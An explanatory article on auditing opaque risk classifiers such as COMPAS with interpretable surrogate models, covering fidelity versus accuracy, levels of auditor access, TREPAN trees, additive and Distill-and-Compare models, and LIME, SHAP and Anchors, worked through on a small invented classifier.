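# Auditing opaque classifiers with interpretable surrogate models in high-stakes decisions

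## What does it mean to audit a classifier that cannot be inspected?

A classifier is a rule or computer program that takes facts about a case, called features, and sorts the case into one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, and a court may use one to separate defendants at low risk of committing another crime from those at high risk. Developers usually give a learning program the records of past cases and their outcomes instead of writing the whole calculation by hand. The program adjusts the calculation until its predictions fit the records.

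Many classifiers compute a risk score, which rises with the estimated chance of the outcome, and then compare it with a threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) writes such a classifier as κ(x; τ), a function that takes a person's data x, applies the threshold τ and returns 0 or 1. Moving τ puts some people into a different class without changing anyone's score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes one defendant whose score of 3 counted as low risk and another whose score of 8 counted as high risk. It also lists nine American states where judges received the results of such assessments at sentencing.

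Those two scores came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary product from Northpointe that has been widely used in US bail and parole decisions. *Machine Bias*, an article from the news organisation ProPublica, argued that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

ProPublica's investigation was an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. The provider is the company or agency that holds the classifier and answers for it, and the auditor is the outside party that checks it. An auditor may want to know which features drive the ratings, whether two groups fare differently, or why a particular person was rated high risk. If the classifier were a short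 printed list of rules, the auditor could answer most of these questions by reading it.

### Complexity and secrecy

A classifier is opaque when the people it affects cannot see how it turns an input into a decision. Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The calculation may be too complicated for any human to understand, as in a large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of intermediate sums. Or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot see it however simple it is. Some classifiers are opaque for both reasons.

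An auditor of a complicated but public classifier at least knows its features and the form of its calculation, and can study it part by part. If the classifier is secret, the auditor may not even be able to submit a test case. Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated, although it draws on more than 130 factors. A company that wants to keep its proprietary model secret also has an incentive to make it more complicated, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a model that uses very few features.

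People can read an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, and compute its output themselves. Whether courts should require such models from the start is a separate dispute. When an opaque classifier is already in use, the auditor has to find a way to describe it.

### An invented classifier

A very small, invented classifier makes the methods easier to follow. Its three yes-or-no inputs are whether the person is under 25, whether they have a prior arrest, and whether the current charge is violent. It rates a person high risk if they are under 25 and have a prior arrest, or if the current charge is violent. It rates everyone else low risk. All eight combinations of inputs are equally likely.

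The person whose rating needs explaining is 23, has one prior arrest and faces a non-violent charge. The first half of the rule applies, so the rating is high. The provider keeps the rule secret from both this person and the auditor.

A surrogate is a simple, readable model that an auditor fits to another model's outputs to describe how that model behaves. A global surrogate describes the classifier's behaviour on all cases, while a local surrogate describes it only on cases close to one person's. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class surrogates as explanations produced after a model is finished, alongside methods such as scoring how much each feature contributed. When fitting a surrogate, the auditor tries to reproduce the classifier's ratings and does not use data on what the people rated later did.

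One possible surrogate for the invented classifier is the single rule "high if the charge is violent". The table shows the two side by side, and its last column adds an invented outcome in which everyone with a prior arrest reoffends and nobody else does.

| Under 25 | Prior arrest | Violent charge | Classifier | Surrogate | Reoffends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | high | high | yes |
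| yes | yes | no | high | low | yes |
| yes | no | yes | high | high | no |
| yes | no | no | low | low | no |
| no | yes | yes | high | high | yes |
| no | yes | no | low | low | yes |
| no | no | yes | high | high | no |
| no | no | no | low | low | no |

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the classifier's over a stated set of cases. For models that return classes, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree. Here they agree on seven of the eight combinations, a fidelity of 87.5%. They disagree only on the second row, which is the 23-year-old's.

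Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match what really happened. The classifier is right on five of the eight rows, or 62.5%, and the surrogate on four, no better than a coin toss. Both models are wrong on the same three rows, where they rate two groups who never reoffend as high risk and one group who always do as low risk. An auditor who looked only at the 87.5% would miss all of this, because fidelity compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's rather than with what really happened. Rudin makes the same distinction when warning that an "explanation" of this kind concerns how a model works rather than how the world works.

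The gap also shows up with real data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using patients who had entered a large trial before April 1995. They then had an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, write surrogates for them. On average, the surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. The AI also listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the models, of the kind that might count as medical discoveries. Only 68 (11%) held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly drawn pairs of features. A real but weak relationship could fail this test, but all 17 well-established risk relationships tested passed. Much of what the surrogates faithfully described was probably noise that the models had picked up in training.

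The purpose of a surrogate determines whether its fidelity to the classifier matters more than its accuracy in predicting real outcomes. *When stakes are high* (2020) tests both separately, because its surrogate is meant to replace the opaque model in daily use and must predict well itself. An auditor who wants to know how a defendant got a rating needs fidelity first, even if the classifier is bad. Judging whether the classifier is good also requires a comparison with real outcomes. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits one readable model to the risk scores and another of the same type to the real outcomes. Differences between the two models give the auditor something to investigate.

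### Four levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on what the provider, or the law, lets the auditor see.

At the lowest level of access, an auditor has only a table of past cases with some of their features and the classifier's recorded scores. Tan and colleagues designed their method for this situation because companies often refuse outsiders unrestricted use of a scoring system. ProPublica got its COMPAS data through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, relied instead on individuals' legal right to demand the data a company holds on them.

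The auditor cannot fill gaps in the records. Suppose the files on the invented classifier contain nobody under 25 with a prior arrest and a non-violent charge. The rule "high if the charge is violent" then has 100% fidelity over those records but misses half of the real rule. The records may also lack features that the classifier used, and Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for this.

Query access is the next level. A query is an input that the auditor submits to the classifier to see its output, and it need not describe a real person. The auditor can submit the 23-year-old's data, then the same data with the age changed to 40, and see the rating drop from high to low. Eight queries reveal everything the invented classifier does. A real classifier with 130 yes-or-no features would allow about 10^39 combinations, so the auditor has to choose which ones to submit.

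Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least query access, mainly because the answers are evidence about the system in use. Training data cannot provide that evidence, because developers can use the same data to build models that behave quite differently. Queries also let the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, and the same test still works after the developer changes the system's internals.

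At the third level, the auditor receives a rating and an explanation for each query. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a protocol for this in which the two sides first agree on a type of explanation. The auditor then picks an input, the provider returns the label and the explanation, and the auditor either gives a verdict or picks another input. For the 23-year-old, the reply might be "high, but low without the prior arrest". This gives the auditor the ratings of two people in one reply, so explanations can reduce the number of queries needed. The main guarantees in *XAudit* assume that the provider answers truthfully.

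An auditor with the full model can read every number in it and run it at will. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this white-box access and uses "grey-box" for partial views of the inner workings. It calls access to documents about how a system was developed and deployed "outside-the-box" access. Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the full model to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. Full access is enough to complete the audit of the invented classifier, since its rule fits in one sentence. A large neural network is still complex even when nothing about it is secret, so the auditor may still want a surrogate.

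Whether a higher level of access is worth seeking depends on the audit question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to audit thousands of other small networks and varied how much the auditors could see. When the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 typically cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That is plausible, since the gap is a property of the outputs. Liu and Yang found something similar with surrogates for two neural networks, where seeing the internal weights raised the share of variation explained from 94.7% to just 95.1%.

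A second task gave the opposite result. The provider sometimes cheated by returning the classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the predicted class did no better than chance at spotting this, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they could see more of the model's interior. The classifiers were artificial and had five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial risk score. Still, the result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that the results of query audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the provider runs the same classifier for the auditor as for everyone else.

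Providers cite trade secrets, the privacy of the people in their data, and security as reasons to resist higher levels of access. Even query access carries some risk for them, because Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use it to reverse-engineer characteristics of a model.

### Who audits

Birhane and colleagues found audits by regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultancies. In court, an expert for the defence or the judge may play the same role. Terms for auditors vary. Cen and Alur use "external" for a firm hired by the provider and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the provider does not pay. Birhane and colleagues call the hired firm "internal" because it has a contract with the organisation being audited.

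How much access auditors get tends to depend on whether they have a contract with the company. According to Birhane and colleagues, auditors without one usually struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation from the company once they publish. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) observes that the vast majority of empirical audits of online platforms infer what the algorithm does from its outputs; its own audit had only part of the code. But some organizations cooperate with outside auditors. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, gave them data and documents when concerns arose about the algorithm it used on student grants, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that their audits revealed the algorithm's discriminatory impact.

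Even an auditor hired under a legal mandate may have little access to the system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor. According to Cen and Alur, its rules call for historical data and allow test inputs only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, so in practice many of these audits examine only recorded scores. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research finding that a New York audit could satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely. The paper also warns that inadequate audits can lend credibility to systems that do not work.

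## How is a readable surrogate of a whole classifier built?

An auditor trains a global surrogate much like an ordinary model, but on the classifier's outputs instead of real outcomes. The sample code in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, does this in a few lines. It records a neural network's predicted class for every case, then fits a small tree to those predictions.

The auditor first needs inputs, which are limited to the recorded cases if the auditor can't query the classifier. An auditor who can query it can generate as many new cases as the budget allows, but they should resemble the people the classifier really rates, because the surrogate describes how the classifier treats the cases it was fitted to. A common approach is to alter real records slightly, for instance by adding a little random noise to each number and occasionally flipping a yes-or-no answer.

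The auditor then records the classifier's output for each input. If the provider reveals numerical scores, these are more useful than classes because they show whether a person was just above the threshold or far above it.

Next comes the choice of a readable type of model, such as trees with at most five questions, and the fitting itself. Vidal and Ferry give a general formula that covers most methods. If f is the classifier and g is a candidate surrogate, the auditor looks for the g that minimises

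L(g, f) + λR(g)

where L measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the classifier's, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets the price of complexity. Finally, the auditor tests the surrogate on cases that played no part in the fitting. A large enough tree can memorise the cases it was fitted to and still be wrong about everyone else.

The auditor can choose from three one-question surrogates for the invented classifier. The best is the violent-charge rule from the earlier table, which disagrees with the classifier only on the 23-year-old's case. "High if under 25" and "high if there is a prior arrest" each agree with the classifier on five of the eight inputs.

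A tree with three questions would match the classifier on all eight cases, but whether the auditor gets that tree depends on λ. If L is the share of disagreements and R the number of questions, the formula's value is 1/8 + λ for the one-question rule and 3λ for the exact tree, so minimizing it selects the simpler rule whenever λ is above 1/16. The formula gives no special weight to the person who asked for the explanation.

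### Trees grown by querying the classifier

A decision tree classifies a case by applying one test at a time. The result of each test determines which branch the case follows, until it reaches a leaf that assigns a class. When a program learns a tree from data, the tests near the leaves are less reliable, because each test divides the cases and the program may have only a handful left from which to choose the last ones.

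Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, saw that this problem disappears when the thing to be learned is another model. Their program, TREPAN, can ask the neural network for more labelled cases wherever it runs short. It starts with a single leaf and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the leaf where a further question could raise fidelity most. The measure is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
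2. It generates new cases that satisfy all the answers leading to that leaf, and gets the network's class for each. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before choosing any question.
3. It chooses the question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by turning it into an "m-of-n" question, which asks whether at least m out of n listed conditions hold.
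4. It closes a new leaf if nearly all the cases there almost certainly belong to one class. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

On the invented classifier, the first question would be whether the charge is violent. Everyone on the "yes" branch is high risk, so that leaf needs no further split. Half of all cases reach the "no" branch, and labelling them all low risk is wrong for a quarter of them, so this leaf's priority is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. An m-of-n question can split these cases: "are at least two of these true: under 25, prior arrest?" This makes the surrogate exact with two questions instead of three.

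Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data. All the figures come from cases held back from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
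| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees predicted real outcomes better than the C4.5 trees in all four tasks, although the difference for gene promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN trees contained 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. The fidelity results are less reassuring for an auditor, since the promoter tree disagreed with its network on about one case in seven. The networks were also tiny by present standards, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer.

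Another weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature separately when it generates cases, so it can query the classifier about unrealistic people, such as a 19-year-old with twenty previous convictions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead estimated the distribution of all the features together, as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and drew new cases for each leaf from the part of the distribution that reaches it. Their trees matched the original models better than trees from CART, another standard program, on every problem they tried.

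One of those problems shows what an auditor can gain from a global surrogate. The opaque model was a random forest, which averages the votes of many trees, and it rated patients' risk of type II diabetes from 384 features. One branch of the surrogate rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these other diagnoses have no known link to diabetes. Patients who had one had probably seen a doctor recently, and the doctor may have advised them on prevention. A clinic that used the forest to decide whom to help would then pass over people who still needed help.

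The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artefact of the surrogate. A ranking of the most influential features would have missed it, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. However, the forest was a poor predictor. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.24 out of 1.

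### One classifier, many trees

An auditor who repeats the extraction with newly generated cases may get a different tree, even though the classifier has not changed. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 generated cases per question, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical. With 20,000, 67% were.

In the invented classifier, for example, once the tree has split on the violent charge, splits on age and prior arrest are exactly equally useful. A small difference in the number of young people between two samples will determine which comes first. Both trees reproduce the classifier exactly, so the difference is harmless unless the auditor reads the order of the splits as a sign of which feature matters more. In a larger tree, an early swap changes every split below it.

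In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) proposed generating cases at each split until a statistical test shows that a new sample would very probably lead to the same question. This can take many queries. In a simulation with only five features, some splits needed about a million cases before all 100 repetitions gave the same tree. They also applied the method to an 88-question depression questionnaire. The resulting tree required answers to at most five questions and agreed with the original model about 90% of the time. However, even with up to 500,000 generated cases per split, the same structure appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

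A later version of the idea works for other readable models too. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) fitted trees of depth three to a random forest that classified breast lesions. With 1,000 generated cases, the most common tree came up in 44 of 100 runs, and more than a quarter of the runs produced a tree with a different first question. When the test could increase the number of cases to as many as 100,000, all 100 runs gave the same tree. On a second data set, with more overlapping features, the share of runs that gave the most common tree rose from 11% to 94%.

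These results are a reason to be cautious about published surrogate trees, most of which come from a single run. They also show an advantage of query access, since an auditor with only a fixed table of records cannot generate more cases to settle a close choice. A stable tree can still be a rough approximation of the classifier, because the test establishes only that the auditor would get the same tree again.

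### Additive models

Instead of a sequence of questions, an additive model gives every feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a starting value and each hᵢ is a curve that shows how much the score rises or falls as feature i changes. The curve can have any shape. For age, it might fall steeply until 30 and then stay flat. The auditor finds the curves by minimising the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's,

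(1/T) Σ (f(xᵗ) − g(xᵗ))²

over the T cases available. A reader can then look at one graph per feature.

With yes-or-no features, each curve shrinks to a single number. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the best additive fit to the invented classifier is

g = 0.75 × (violent charge) + 0.25 × (under 25) + 0.25 × (prior arrest)

This is more informative than the one-question rule because it shows that all three features matter. But youth and a prior arrest affect the classifier's output only in combination, and a sum cannot represent that. The model spreads the joint effect over the two features and gives the 23-year-old 0.5 instead of the true value of 1, its largest error on any of the eight inputs. An auditor who rates everyone with 0.5 or more as high would match all eight classes but would still wrongly believe that youth adds to a person's risk score regardless of record and charge.

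Interactions of this kind are the main difficulty with additive surrogates. The auditor can add curves for pairs of features, hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), but the graphs are then harder to read. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, mostly kept to single-feature curves and tested how much they captured. They trained a neural network on pneumonia data in which doctors had grouped measurements such as breathing rate into bands, then gave the surrogate only the ungrouped measurements. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the boundaries between the bands.

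They also compared their surrogates with three other ways of summarising a whole network as a sum of feature effects. On a loan-scoring task, the surrogates' typical error was about 1.7 points, against 3.9 to 5.9 for the alternatives. On a credit data set, all the methods were almost equally close. In a later version of the paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) write that such methods differ in how they represent the non-additive parts of a model, so two honest auditors using different methods could draw different curves for the same classifier.

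### Distill-and-Compare

A surrogate's curves show which features raise the classifier's score, but not whether they should. *Distill-and-Compare* therefore uses its second model, fitted to real outcomes, as a standard of comparison. Tan and colleagues call this the outcome model and the surrogate the mimic model. Both use the same features and records, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other. The method uses additive models because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

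In the invented data, reoffending depends only on prior arrest. If the auditor fits both models by least squares, the comparison looks like this:

| Feature | Weight in the mimic model | Weight in the outcome model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent charge | 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Under 25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Prior arrest | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

The classifier gives far too much weight to violent charges and far too little to prior arrests. The auditor did not have to suspect either fault in advance. Tan and colleagues consider this a key advantage over audits that test one or two chosen features.

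Curves fitted to limited data vary by chance. To separate real differences from this noise, Tan and colleagues refit both models on many random splits of the data, measure how much the gap between the curves varies, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the gap. Where the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each interval applies to a single point, such as age 50, not the whole curve, so an auditor who checks dozens of curves should expect a few false alarms.

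The comparison also requires the two models to share a scale. A score of 400 out of 500 may not mean twice the risk of a score of 200. In the Chicago police data, for example, risk was almost unrelated to the score below about 350, then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues therefore learn a transformation that keeps the scores in the same order but makes their relationship to the observed log-odds of the outcome linear. They applied this calibration step to the two of their four data sets where the relationship was not already linear.

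They justify the transformation by assuming that a risk score ought to be calibrated and that any distortion comes from later processing or from a change in the population. If the provider's score itself exaggerates the risk of people in the middle of the range, the transformation corrects that fault before the audit begins, so the audit could miss it.

### A test for missing features

The method depends on the auditor's table containing the features that the classifier used. Tan and colleagues check this by testing whether the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model are correlated. A positive correlation suggests that the table is missing an important feature. For example, if the classifier uses employment history, which also predicts reoffending, but the table omits it, the mimic model will mispredict some of the scores and the outcome model will mispredict some of the outcomes,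 and these errors will tend to involve the same people.

The correlations were at or close to zero for three of the four data sets, and clearly positive only for ProPublica's COMPAS records. A result near zero does not rule out a missing feature, because the test can detect one only if it affects both the score and the outcome. If a provider used something with no bearing on the outcome, such as a person's taste in music, an auditor would want to know, but the test would probably miss it because the outcome model would be no less accurate without it.

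### Checks where the answer was known

Two of the four audits could be checked against a known answer. The first used a published score that estimates whether a person stopped by New York police under the "Stop-and-Frisk" policy was carrying a weapon. The score gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 records from 2012 and gave the mimic model 40 features. The model recovered all three weights and gave every other feature a weight of 0. This was an easy test because the score is a simple sum, which an additive model can match perfectly.

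The second case was harder. The Chicago Police Department had released arrest data behind a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data contained 16 features, and the department said the score used eight of them. The mimic model received all 16. Its curves varied for the eight that the department named and were flat for the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model's predictions did depend on those other eight features, so the flat curves were not merely due to the features carrying no information.

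A flat curve for race supports the department's statement that the score did not use race, but it does not show that the score treats racial groups alike. The curve shows only what race adds once the other features are in the model. If a feature such as arrest history differs between groups, the scores will differ too. Tan and colleagues also warn that removing race from a model's inputs spreads any bias over the features that correlate with race.

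No such answer key was available for Lending Club, an online lender. Tan and colleagues studied its ratings of loans issued from 2007 to 2011, all of which had ended, and let the models include pairs of features. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. The company may have updated its ratings cautiously and lagged behind events.

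The two curves may also differ because there are too few cases in that range, the classifier is too simple to represent the pattern, or a missing feature interacts with the ones in the table. Tan and colleagues say they cannot tell which cause applies without further testing. Such a difference gives an auditor reason to ask the provider a specific question.

They also fitted a random forest to the same scores to see how much fidelity was lost by using a readable model. The typical error for Lending Club was 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36, both for the forest and for the additive model with pairwise interactions. For Chicago, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 500 was 14.0 points for the forest and 16.5 for the additive model, so the police score contained some structure that the additive model's curves did not show.

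### What newer work has added

TREPAN builds its tree greedily, choosing the best question at each point without looking ahead. Vidal and Ferry describe solvers that search for the best overall tree of a given size, and note that an auditor can reuse them by replacing the true labels with the classifier's outputs. They also describe an algorithm for "born-again trees", which finds the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a random forest on every possible input. This tree is perfectly faithful to the forest, but building it requires the full model, and it may still be too large to read.

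*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) keeps TREPAN's approach of querying the model but uses statistical learning theory to estimate how many cases and questions the tree needs. Its case study looks for gender bias in language models, rather than using the small tables common in TREPAN's day. *ReasonX* focuses on querying the tree once it is built. Users can ask, for example, what would have to change for a different result, and the program measures how faithful the answers are to the original classifier. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, a language model replaced the fitting program.

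## How is a single decision explained?

The best one-question surrogate for the invented classifier gets just one case wrong, that of the 23-year-old whose rating needs explaining. An auditor who only has to explain this rating can study only how the classifier treats this case and variations on it. Researchers proposed four well-known ways of doing so between 2016 and 2018. All of them require query access, or a provider who runs the method for the auditor.

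### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a procedure for fitting a local surrogate around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. The auditor makes many variations on the person's data by changing some of the features at random.
2. The auditor submits each variation to the classifier and records the output.
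3. The auditor gives each variation z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real case x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. The auditor fits a linear model g with at most K features, choosing the one that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the classifier.

To pick the K features, Ribeiro and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small weights to exactly zero. The trade-off between fit and simplicity is the same as in a global surrogate, except that here samples are weighted by their closeness to the case being explained.

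The smallest useful neighbourhood of the 23-year-old contains the person and the three people who differ from them in one feature. Raising the age to 25 or more gives a low rating, and so does removing the prior arrest. Making the charge violent leaves the rating high. One linear function fits all four cases exactly:

g = (under 25) + (prior arrest) − 1

The charge has a weight of zero, which is right, because changing only the charge would not change this person's rating.

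A wider neighbourhood gives a different answer. Suppose the auditor uses all eight cases and takes D² to be the number of changed features. The fitted weights then depend on σ as follows:

| Width σ | Under 25 | Prior arrest | Violent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a very large σ, all cases count equally and the local surrogate becomes the global additive one. The row for 1.3 matters in practice because LIME's default width is about 1.3 for three features. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give this default as three quarters of the square root of the number of features and remark that a width of this size is not truly local. Here it would make the charge look like the most important feature for someone whose rating does not depend on it.

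LIME can still expose serious faults that are not apparent from a classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

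If the classifier's output bends sharply even close to the case, no linear model will describe it faithfully, whatever settings the auditor chooses. The auditor can still measure how well the surrogate fits the variations and report that figure with the explanation.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the idea for explaining predictions and named their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

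For the invented classifier, the average is 0.625, because five of the eight cases are high. This is the base value, the best guess about a person of whom nothing is known. The auditor then reveals the 23-year-old's features one at a time and notes how the expected rating moves. Learning that the person is under 25 raises it to 0.75, and learning about the prior arrest as well raises it to 1. Because the size of each step depends on the order, the method averages over all the orders:

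| Order of revealing | Under 25 | Prior arrest | Non-violent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, record, charge | +0.125 | +0.25 | 0 |
| age, charge, record | +0.125 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| record, age, charge | +0.25 | +0.125 | 0 |
| record, charge, age | +0.5 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| charge, age, record | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| charge, record, age | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| Average | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.21 |

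The averages add up to 0.375, exactly the gap between the base value and the person's rating of 1. In general, with v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and M for the number of features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

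Lundberg and Lee defend this formula as the only additive explanation with three properties. The contributions must add up to the classifier's output; a missing feature must get no credit; and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME with its usual settings violates the first property, the third, or both.

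An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, which means 8 values for three features and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a weighted linear fit like LIME's. The auditor samples sets of features. For each set, they keep the person's own values for the features in it, fill in the others from other people's records, query the classifier and average the outputs. They then fit a linear model to these averages, giving a set of size s the weight

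(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the fit to start at the base value and end at the person's own output. For the invented classifier, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit reproduces the averages in the table.

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one or nine features 70 times as much weight as a set of five. It therefore weights cases that share almost nothing with the person as heavily as cases that share almost everything, while LIME gives more weight to cases that resemble the person. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats Kernel SHAP as one instance of a general method of local approximation, with its own neighbourhood and error measure. Swapping LIME's weights for Shapley weights significantly changes how much credit each feature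 gets for non-linear effects, according to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

Filling in features from other people's records can produce combinations that do not resemble real cases. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that both Kernel SHAP and LIME can query the classifier about such combinations, a weakness they share with TREPAN.

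The result also depends on whose records the auditor uses for comparison. If the comparison group contains only people with a prior arrest, the base value rises to 0.75. The 23-year-old's Shapley values become 0.375 for being under 25, −0.125 for the non-violent charge and 0 for the prior arrest, since everyone in the group has one. The rating still depends on that arrest, but the Shapley values now divide up the difference between this person's rating and a different average. A reader needs to know which group the auditor chose to interpret the zero.

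### Anchors

A linear explanation comes with no indication of how far from the case it still holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed short rules as a remedy for this weakness of their own earlier method. An anchor is a set of conditions that, when they hold, nearly always lead the classifier to the same decision. They define two measures for a rule A that is true of the person x:

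- Precision is the share of cases satisfying A that get the same decision as x.
- Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy A.

The auditor sets a minimum precision, which was 95% in their experiments, and looks for the rule with the greatest coverage that reaches it.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds the person's own facts one by one. For the 23-year-old, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625, the share of all cases rated high. Adding "under 25" or "prior arrest" raises it to 0.75, while adding "non-violent charge" lowers it to 0.25. Together, "under 25" and "prior arrest" reach a precision of 1 with a coverage of 0.25, so they form the anchor. Including the charge would halve the coverage without raising the precision. With a minimum precision of 0.7, the search would have stopped at a single condition such as "under 25", which covers half of all cases and is wrong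 for a quarter of them.

A real classifier has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor estimates a rule's precision by sampling. The algorithm uses most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and it keeps the ten best at each stage so one poor early choice does not spoil the result. It accepts a rule only once the samples show, at a confidence level the auditor sets, that the rule's precision is high enough.

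Ribeiro and colleagues explained several classifiers, including one that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One anchor for a "rearrested" prediction was that the person was male, black and not married, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime that was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. The rule is certainly a reason for alarm, but it shows only that these conditions together are enough for the prediction. To find out whether a white man with the same record would have got a different prediction, the auditor would have to change the race and query the model again.

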